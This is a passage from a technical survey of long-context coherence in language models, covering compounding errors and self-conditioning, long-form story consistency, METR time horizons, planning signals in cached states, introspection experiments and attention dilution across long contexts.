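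The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model writes 58 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 25, then 83 counts as a correct turn. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

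In the first experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning tokens. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, so its average accuracy per turn was at most about 95.5%. At a constant 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

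Nearly all the models could do a single step, but larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. They struggled when they had to keep the total up to date while doing the lookups. For most models, about a tenth of the samples broke the required answer format, which also counted as an error.

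### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, perhaps because the context was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone accounted for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

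A likely cause is training on next-token prediction, which rewards the most plausible continuation. When a transcript is full of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, so developers can't simply remove it.

Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy over long histories, but not the loss caused by errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose.

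Qwen3 models trained to reason through reinforcement learning were about as accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over plausible continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. Chain-of-thought prompting did not protect Gemma 3 models, even when the inserted history included matching reasoning. Writing out the steps is therefore probably not enough without reinforcement learning or the removal of earlier reasoning, though this compares different model families.

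The researchers tried three other remedies:

- **A shorter history.** When Gemma 3 12B could see only its most recent turns, it kept an accurate total for significantly longer, and smaller windows worked better. This suits a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In the conversation about antibiotics, the same window would have removed the allergy.
- **Instructions to recheck.** Telling Gemma 3 models to verify their previous total helped in early turns, but the additional text filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
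- **Voting.** Gemma 3 12B answered each turn many times and the most common answer won. Using as many tokens as a chain of thought, this gave only a small improvement.

The voting result fits the explanation for why written steps help. Generating answers in parallel adds computation, but the model cannot use intermediate results from one answer in another.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning make up about 20% of those on GAIA (a set of questions for assistants with tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that repeats a bad search may be following its own earlier example or may be unable to find a better one.

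### How many steps in one answer

In the last experiment, each model received all the words at once and gave only the final total. The table shows the largest number of words for which each model was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
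| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so most of the difference between them comes from reasoning and the training for it. None of the large models tested without reasoning, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, managed more than six steps.

By the compounding formula, completing 120 steps with an 80% chance of success requires 99.81% accuracy per step, and completing 2,176 steps at the same success rate requires 99.99%. An increase of less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step thus allows about 18 times as many steps. For models that recheck their work, these figures describe the accuracy after corrections.

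In principle, a transformer could learn to add a long list of numbers in parallel without writing anything, so future models might improve at this task without getting better at long sequences of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with products of two-by-two matrices, which computer scientists believe a fixed number of layers can't compute for arbitrarily long lists. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning tokens, but could multiply many more with them.

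### Repetition and short outputs

Long pieces of prose have no single correct answer, but early models clearly failed at them by getting stuck in loops. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues found that when GPT-2 always took the most probable token, nearly three quarters of its continuations ended by repeating a phrase over and over. Each repetition made the next one more probable, much as a wrong total in a calculation makes further wrong totals more probable.

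Nucleus sampling chooses at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set value, such as 0.95. If the candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the software picks among the first three, which add up to 0.97. Random choice breaks repetitive loops, and leaving out improbable tokens avoids most nonsense, but nucleus sampling does nothing to keep a plot consistent.

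Later models rarely looped, but they stopped early. In *LongWriter* (2024), Yushi Bai and colleagues reported that models able to read 100,000 tokens seldom wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when a user asked for far more. They suspected this was because few of the examples used to train models to follow instructions had long answers. To test this, they trained the same model on three sets of examples, with answers of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

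Bai and colleagues then created 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Since no available model would write such long answers in a single response, they had GPT-4o plan the paragraphs of each answer, with a word count for each, and then write them in order. A model trained on these examples could write more than 10,000 words in a single response. The training examples had limited the output length, and neither the context window nor the architecture had to change.

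### Contradictions in long stories

A model that writes 10,000 words can still contradict itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 prompts that asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 gave the model only a minimal premise, 432 asked it to continue an opening, 422 to expand an outline, and 395 to connect a given beginning to a given ending.

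The researchers divided contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | An event lasts three days in one chapter and a week in another |
| Characterization | A character forgets something they witnessed |
| World-building | The story breaks its own rules of magic |
| Factual detail | A character's name or eye colour changes |
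| Narrative style | The narrator switches from "she" to "I" |

OpenAI's o4-mini model looked for the errors by extracting passages that might conflict and comparing them in pairs. It had to quote both sides of every contradiction. Li and colleagues tested this checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, while two professional web novelists found 171, and 88% of the checker's reports were correct.

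The next table shows some of the results, ranked by errors per 10,000 words.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.53 | 4,949 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.67 | 13,393 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 3,227 |
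| LongAlign-13B | 3.66 | 1,624 |

Li and colleagues conclude that most models still struggle with consistency, but the leading models' results look better than that. The checker found about one error in every eleven stories by GPT-5, and even if it missed half the errors, most of the stories would contain none. Some models failed more obviously on length. GPT-4o wrote about an eighth of what the prompts asked for, and shorter stories have fewer facts to contradict.

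Errors were most common in factual details and timelines. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of the story's length after the original fact, and contradictions about dates or times came 30% after it. In a 9,000-word story, 31% is about 2,800 words, which fits easily in the context window of every model in the table, so the earlier fact was still available to attention but the model failed to use it.

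Models tended to be less certain where they made errors. For Qwen3-4B, the average uncertainty in passages with errors was equivalent to an even choice among 2.4 tokens, compared with 2.1 for whole stories. That difference is too small to identify an error by itself, but it could help software decide which passages to check.

The number of errors per story grew roughly in proportion to length. A 10,000-word story has far more pairs of facts that could conflict than two 5,000-word stories, so one might expect faster growth. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined length more directly by requiring at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words for the same 20 prompts. It also tested a system that checks the story as the model writes it.

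ConWriter writes one scene at a time. It keeps a fixed record of the premise, characters and rules, and a second record of events and each character's location and knowledge. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. If a draft breaks one of these conditions, the model rewrites the sentences that caused the problem. Only an accepted scene can update the second record, so an error is less likely to spread to later scenes.

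The table gives errors per 10,000 words, averaged over Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Minimum length | Model alone | With ConWriter |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.17 |

For the models alone, the density of errors did not rise steadily with length. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors must lead to more and more errors, at least up to 12,000 words. But 20 stories is a very small sample. Qwen3.5-Plus's score of 0.17 at 3,000 words represents one error across all 20 stories, so a second would have doubled the score.

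ConWriter's advantage is more consistent, since it matched or beat each of the three models at every length. In one test, it also used 3 to 13 times as many tokens per story. With GPT-5 it worked only at the shortest length, because in longer stories GPT-5 often failed to fix the reported errors, or fixed them but missed the required length.

### Time horizons

Work with tools is another kind of long output. An agent, a model that acts through software, may write and run programs for hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how demanding such work can be. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The original method fits a curve of the form

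$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ the horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the decline. With $\beta=1$, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 80% of the tasks that take people about 7 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that Sinha and colleagues quoted in 2025.

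The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long a model stayed coherent. An expert might spend a day on a problem that a model solves in a few minutes because it has already learned the method. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty even within METR's tasks. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from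 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Tools also help an agent work on long tasks. By running its program after every change, it can find many errors that a novelist would have to notice by rereading. It can also keep notes in files or replace old messages with a summary, so that it depends less on attention to distant text. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The first two are closely related to coherence, while reasoning and tool use are more general skills.

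The length of task a model can complete depends on its skill at that kind of work as well as on how well it remembers the goal. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

Judgment is another limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that needs no long sequence of actions.

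## From 2023: whether cached states carry plans

A model can write intermediate results into the text as reasoning tokens, but it may also pass results from token to token without writing them down. The key and value of a line break, for example, are computed from a vector that has been through many layers, so they can carry more information than the fact that a line ended. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether cached states also contain preparation for text the model has not yet written, or only a processed record of the text so far.

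### How earlier computation reaches later tokens

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that attention is the only path between positions. So if a model works something out at one token and does not write it down, later tokens can get it only through keys and values. They can use it only in layers above the one that computed it, as with the unwritten 783 in the pencil problem.

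The causal mask lets information move along this path only from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a story introduces a kind doctor and reveals 2,000 tokens later that she is the murderer. The cached entries for her first scene don't change. The revelation adds new entries, and later queries have to give those more weight. If a model dropped a plan halfway through a paragraph, the old plan would likewise stay in the cache beside the new one.

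### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues found that they could predict several upcoming tokens, with some success, from a single internal vector. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something at one token that does not help to predict the next token but will help with later ones.
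- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes only what helps with the next token, and later tokens happen to need the same information.

Training could produce pre-caching because it reduces the prediction errors at all tokens together. If $\ell_j$ is the error at token $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at token $i$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

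The terms with $j=i$ adjust the computation at a token to improve that token's own prediction, and those with $j>i$ adjust it to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the terms with $j>i$, which they call myopic training. Later tokens can still read the earlier keys and values, but training no longer shapes the earlier computation to suit them. If a myopic model performs as well as an ordinary one, the features computed for each token's own prediction are also sufficient for later predictions, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis claims.

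The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A two-layer model receives random numbers one at a time. It usually has to repeat the current number $x$, but occasionally it must give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Such a small model has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each step and add them up later. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this even when the sum was due only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

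Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs explain most of what this small model gained from earlier tokens. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. But those models had already been through ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from it. A passage of 64 tokens is also too short to show whether a model prepares for text a page later.

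Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap when they trained tiny models on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to read from both kinds of model, so simple grammar did not need pre-caching.

Some of the gap may come from preparation that isn't planning. To complete a repeated name such as "Mary Poppins", a model can label each token with the one before it. At the next "Mary", it finds the token labeled "after Mary" and predicts "Poppins". The label doesn't help predict the token right after the first "Poppins", so it counts as pre-caching. But it is closer to an index entry than to a plan, since it describes only text that already exists.

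### What probes can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as a future token, from a model's internal vectors. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied probes to Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In ordinary text, the probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing common tokens. In rhyming couplets, the rhyme came an average of about eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better.

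A successful probe does not prove that the model has a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6..., a probe could predict many future tokens although the task requires no planning. They therefore set two conditions for planning. The model's internal representation of the planned word must cause it to write that word later, and must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but this would not meet the second condition because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

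Rofin and colleagues looked for the source of look-ahead in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They worked with features, which are directions in the internal vectors that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. They removed one feature at a time at a single token and compared the effects:

$$Q=\frac{\text{total change in later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching. Features with very high or very low $Q$ were often related to programming or formal structure. Maps fitted to predict tokens up to five places further on relied less on features with a high $Q$ than on features that also mattered for the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. This result describes average text, so a model could still plan on the rarer occasions that require it.

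### Planned rhymes

Planning helps with rhyme, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

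The researchers then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Changing the features at other tokens had no such effect. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and the plan had to pass through the keys and values of the line break. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

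Other models seem to plan ahead less. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model represented "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed, but strengthening their features for the planned word improved their choices. In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyming word in advance, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to lead to that word.

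Ma and Rui tested whether models use the information that probes find at the line break. They replaced the internal vector at a poem's line break with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. Most of the effect came through five attention heads, which copied information from the rhyme word to the line break.

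In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. Probes could decode the rhyme at the line break, but these models later used the last word of the first line instead, so they could rhyme without a plan at the line break.

### How far ahead

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that need different amounts of foresight. They trained small models on each task and sorted the internal states into a limited set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the code $a$ for the prompt and the code $b$ for the state that determines a later token:

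$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. On sentences from an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the models had to find a path between two points in a network, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths, the prompt's states held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. They also held information about a second correct path that the model did not write.

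Mutual information does not establish causation, so these results show what the states contain, but not whether the model uses that information. The table lists them with the other studies.

| Study | Text | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | "a" or "an" before a noun | 2 tokens |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku | One line, 7 words in the example |
| Ma and Rui | Couplets, Gemma-3-27B | One line, about 8 tokens |
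| Ma and Rui | Ordinary text | Fewer than 8 tokens |
| Rofin and colleagues | Ordinary text | Tested to about 5 tokens, mostly breadcrumbs |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Artificial grammar | Mostly within 10 tokens |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Paths in a network | Up to 4 intermediate points |

All of these distances are much shorter than a long paragraph. Most of the methods test for particular words, so they could miss a vague intention such as giving a story a sad ending. But on this evidence, hidden plans help a model finish a line, while longer works probably depend more on written plans and on the model rereading its earlier text.

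### Adding a concept to an earlier turn

A different kind of experiment changes the cached states directly and leaves the text alone. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in four steps:

1. They derived a vector for a concept, such as death, by comparing the model's internal states on prompts that did and did not mention it.
2. They added the vector in the middle third of the layers while the model processed a fixed first message and reply, and stored the resulting keys and values.
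3. They stopped adding the vector.
4. They asked in the next message whether someone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of "yes".

The words of the conversation were the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cache.

| Question | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 0.3% | 0.2% |
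| After a document on how models could detect injections | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The model's internal states suggest that it can detect injections, despite the result in the first row. A few layers below the top, "yes" became very probable after an injection, but the last layers suppressed it. Detection rates also depended heavily on the prompt, so a single rate means little unless the prompt is reported with it. When the researchers put filler text before the question and asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, accuracy reached 84%, where guessing would give 50%. The explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%.

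Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model pick the concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, readings from a layer near the top gave the right answer 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Random noise of the same strength hardly changed the answers about injection, and injecting a concept hardly changed the answers to simple factual questions. But answers to questions with a common misconception, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 percentage points, so some of the effect may be a general push towards "yes" when the model is unsure.

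Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, doubt that such models recognize the concept itself. In most of their tests, the injection continued while the model answered. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, with no false alarms in 30 trials. But it named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". In one setting with a strong injection, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

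One objection to *Latent Introspection* is that its design can't separate recognizing a concept from becoming more likely to mention it. Altering the cache towards the concept of death could make "death" the most likely choice from a list without the model detecting anything unusual. The objection matters more for claims about introspection than for claims about the cache, because either way, altering the cached state from an earlier turn changed a later answer while the text stayed the same.

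Such a state can also leave the output unaffected until a question makes it relevant. In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers added a concept, such as lightning, to Claude Sonnet 4.5's states during the user's message. In most trials, the model named the concept when its reply reached the point of reporting an injected thought, but the injection did not make it write the word earlier. The researchers had begun the reply with a claim that the model had detected something, so the experiment tests whether the model can name the concept, not whether it can detect the injection.

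### Judging whether an output was intended

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a more practical use of earlier states. Researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When they then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

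In other trials, they added a representation of "bread" to the model's states before the answer. The model then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the same representation after the answer, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect, so the model was evidently drawing on its states from before the answer, and not just on how well the word fitted the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

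The ability is unreliable. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 directly about injected thoughts, it detected and named them in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and the standard Claude models gave essentially no false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates without false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a model into an assistant. All these experiments rely on artificial states, so they show that models can use the path, but not how often they do so in ordinary conversation.

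### Speed-up or memory

An exact cache can be seen as just a speed-up, because it leaves the output unchanged, or as a memory, because it holds results that don't appear in the text. These descriptions are compatible, since the model can recompute those results from the text.

In another test in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Its internal state already represented soccer just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced soccer with rugby in that state, the model answered "Rugby". The choice was therefore present before the model wrote the word. But deleting the cache and reprocessing the same prompt would have led to soccer again, and a planned rhyme would be recovered in the same way.

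The two descriptions differ when the text no longer determines the cached states. An injected concept disappears if the model reprocesses the conversation, because it was never in the text. After eviction, the remaining entries may carry traces of deleted tokens that the model could not rebuild from the remaining text. Removing reasoning tokens from earlier turns has a similar effect. The model computed the states of its visible reply while it could attend to the reasoning, so if it later reprocesses the reply without the reasoning, it may lose any conclusion it did not write into the reply.

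## From 2023: how well models use a long context

A model can't necessarily use everything in its context window. Its effective context, the length it can use well, also depends on where the relevant text is, how much similar text surrounds it and what the model has to do with it. The most popular early check was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Recent models almost always find the sentence, but the test measures only one fairly easy skill.

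### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, showed that how often models answer correctly depends on where the answer appears in the context. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 10 documents.

| Model | Answer in 1st document | 5th | 10th |
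|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.8 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
| LongChat-13B | 72.1 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Claude 1.3 | 62.9 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| MPT-30B | 60.2 | 56.2 | 59.7 |

Most models did best when the answer was near the start or the end, so plotting accuracy against position gives a U-shaped curve. With 20 documents, Claude 1.3 scored 59.9% when the answer was in the first position, 55.9% in the fifth and 60.1% in the last. The drop in the middle ranged from about 4 points for Claude to more than 15 for GPT-3.5. With ten documents, a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window scored within 0.2 points of the original at each reported position, so the larger window did not help it use the text.

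In a second task, models had to look up one entry in a long list of labels and values. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) notes that no model in either task did equally well at every position.

Training can reduce the problem. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) suggests that models may pay too little attention to the relevant text, and describes a model trained on questions whose answers could be anywhere in the context. This model beat others with windows four times as long at answering questions from several documents. Shuffling the documents still lowered its accuracy, but by less than for the other models.

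### Effective context

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how performance changes with length by running the same kinds of task at 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It counted a length as effective if the model scored higher at that length than Llama 2 7B did at 4,000 tokens. On the two question-answering tasks, Llama 2 7B scored 49.7% at 4,000 tokens.

The last column of the table applies a different standard to the same scores. It gives the longest tested length at which a model kept at least 90% of its own score at 4,000 tokens.

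| Model | Advertised window | Score at 4K | Score at 128K | Effective length, RULER | Effective length, 90% standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 1M | 81.9 | 74.1 | over 128K | at least 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 79.0 | 59.0 | 128K | 16K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 77.2 | 47.6 | 64K | 32K |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 80.8 | 47.2 | 64K | 16K |

GPT-4's score on RULER fell by a quarter between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens but still met the benchmark's pass mark. An effective context length therefore means little unless the task and the pass mark are also given.

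### Attention dilution

One cause of these losses is the softmax, which makes a relevant token compete for attention with everything else in the text. If it scores $s$ points above $n$ distractors with equal scores, its weight is

$$a=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

With $s=10$, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 distractors, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million.

Models can counter this in several ways. Training on long texts favors larger leads. Multiplying the scores by 1.81, as YaRN can, would turn a lead of 10 into 18.1 and raise the entry's weight among a million distractors from 2% to 99%. Sparse attention instead reduces the number of distractors. A lightly compressed layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads 1,152 entries, so an entry with a lead of 10 would get 95% of the weight if the indexer selects it.

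Distractors that resemble the relevant text do much more harm than unrelated ones. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Each Token Count*, define attention dilution as the share of the weight that goes to distractors. They proved that if $m$ distractors score no more than $\Delta$ below the best of $u$ relevant tokens, the dilution $\delta$ is at least

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{e^{-\Delta}\,m/u}{1+e^{-\Delta}\,m/u}$$

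If 1,000 distractors have attention scores within 3 points of a single relevant token's score, they receive at least 98% of the attention weight. If they trailed by 10 points, it would take 1.1 million of them to receive the same share. A sales report full of similar figures can therefore be harder to search than a much longer and more varied text.

Near misses lower accuracy in practice. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked them to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each a sorted run with two neighbouring words swapped, as in "apple, cloud, bread, dance, eagle". GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all lost accuracy as the researchers added decoys and other difficulties. In a related task, most models did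 much worse when asked for all matching runs instead of one, although the text still contained only one. Dilution alone can't explain that result, because the text and its distractors were the same in both versions, but a model asked for all matches also had to rule out every other run.

Dilution does not explain the U-shaped curve either, since the formula does not depend on where the relevant token is. Models probably use information in the middle of the context less well because of their training and how they represent positions.

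### Higher accuracy with a smaller cache

If distractors dilute attention, removing them should help. If eviction dropped 99% of the million distractors in the example above and kept the relevant token, that token's attention weight would rise from 2% to 69%.

Bui and colleagues trained small networks, called retention gates, to decide which cache entries to drop, without changing the language model's own weights. When a token enters the cache, each head's gate predicts a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the token's priority after $k$ more tokens is roughly $\beta^k$. With $\beta=0.999$, a token keeps 37% of its priority after 1,000 tokens, but with $\beta=0.99$ it keeps almost none. All heads and layers share the same cache space, so heads that rely on older text can keep more of it.

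The table compares this method with the full cache on two tests. The budget is the average number of entries per head.

| Test | Model | Full cache | Budget of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | Phi-3-mini | 28.8% | 31.4% |
| MathVision, mathematics with images | Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.7% | 52.6% |

These gains are small. The LongBench-v2 scores correspond to 76 and 83 correct answers out of 264, and random guessing would give 66. On MathVision, the model solved 12 more of the 304 problems with the smaller cache than with the full one. It also did better with the smaller cache at 256 and 512 entries, but its score fell to 33.9% at 64.

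Less dilution may not explain the whole gain, because the gates learned partly from correct answers in their training data and could have learned something else that helps. The training material also made a difference on a mathematics competition, where a model with 1,024 entries scored 75.0% with gates trained on mathematics and 56.2% with gates trained on general questions. Bui and colleagues note that less dilution does not guarantee better answers.

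Dropping the wrong entries is still very harmful. SnapKV, which relies on recent attention, scored only 15.1% on MathVision with the same budget. Most old tokens seem dispensable. In one head of a small Qwen model, only 14% of tokens were among the 256 best matches for any query at least 4,096 tokens later. But a rarely needed fact, such as the penicillin allergy, could easily be among the other 86%.

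### MRCR and GraphWalks

As simple retrieval tests became too easy, developers turned to two harder ones. One is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), which DeepSeek used to test V4-Pro. It presents a conversation in which the user asks for many pieces of writing, often in nearly identical requests. The model must then reproduce a particular piece, such as the third poem about frogs.

The other, GraphWalks, tests several connected lookups. The context lists the arrows between points in a large network, and the model has to find, for example, every point a given number of steps from a starting point. With the arrows A→B, B→C, B→D and D→E, the points two steps from A are C and D. The model has to find B before it can look for C and D.

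In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on open models, using MRCR with four similar items. The table shows scores in per cent.

| Model | MRCR, 8K | MRCR, 128K | GraphWalks, 8K | GraphWalks, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 94.3 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.1 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 42.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.1 | 19.9 | 75.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

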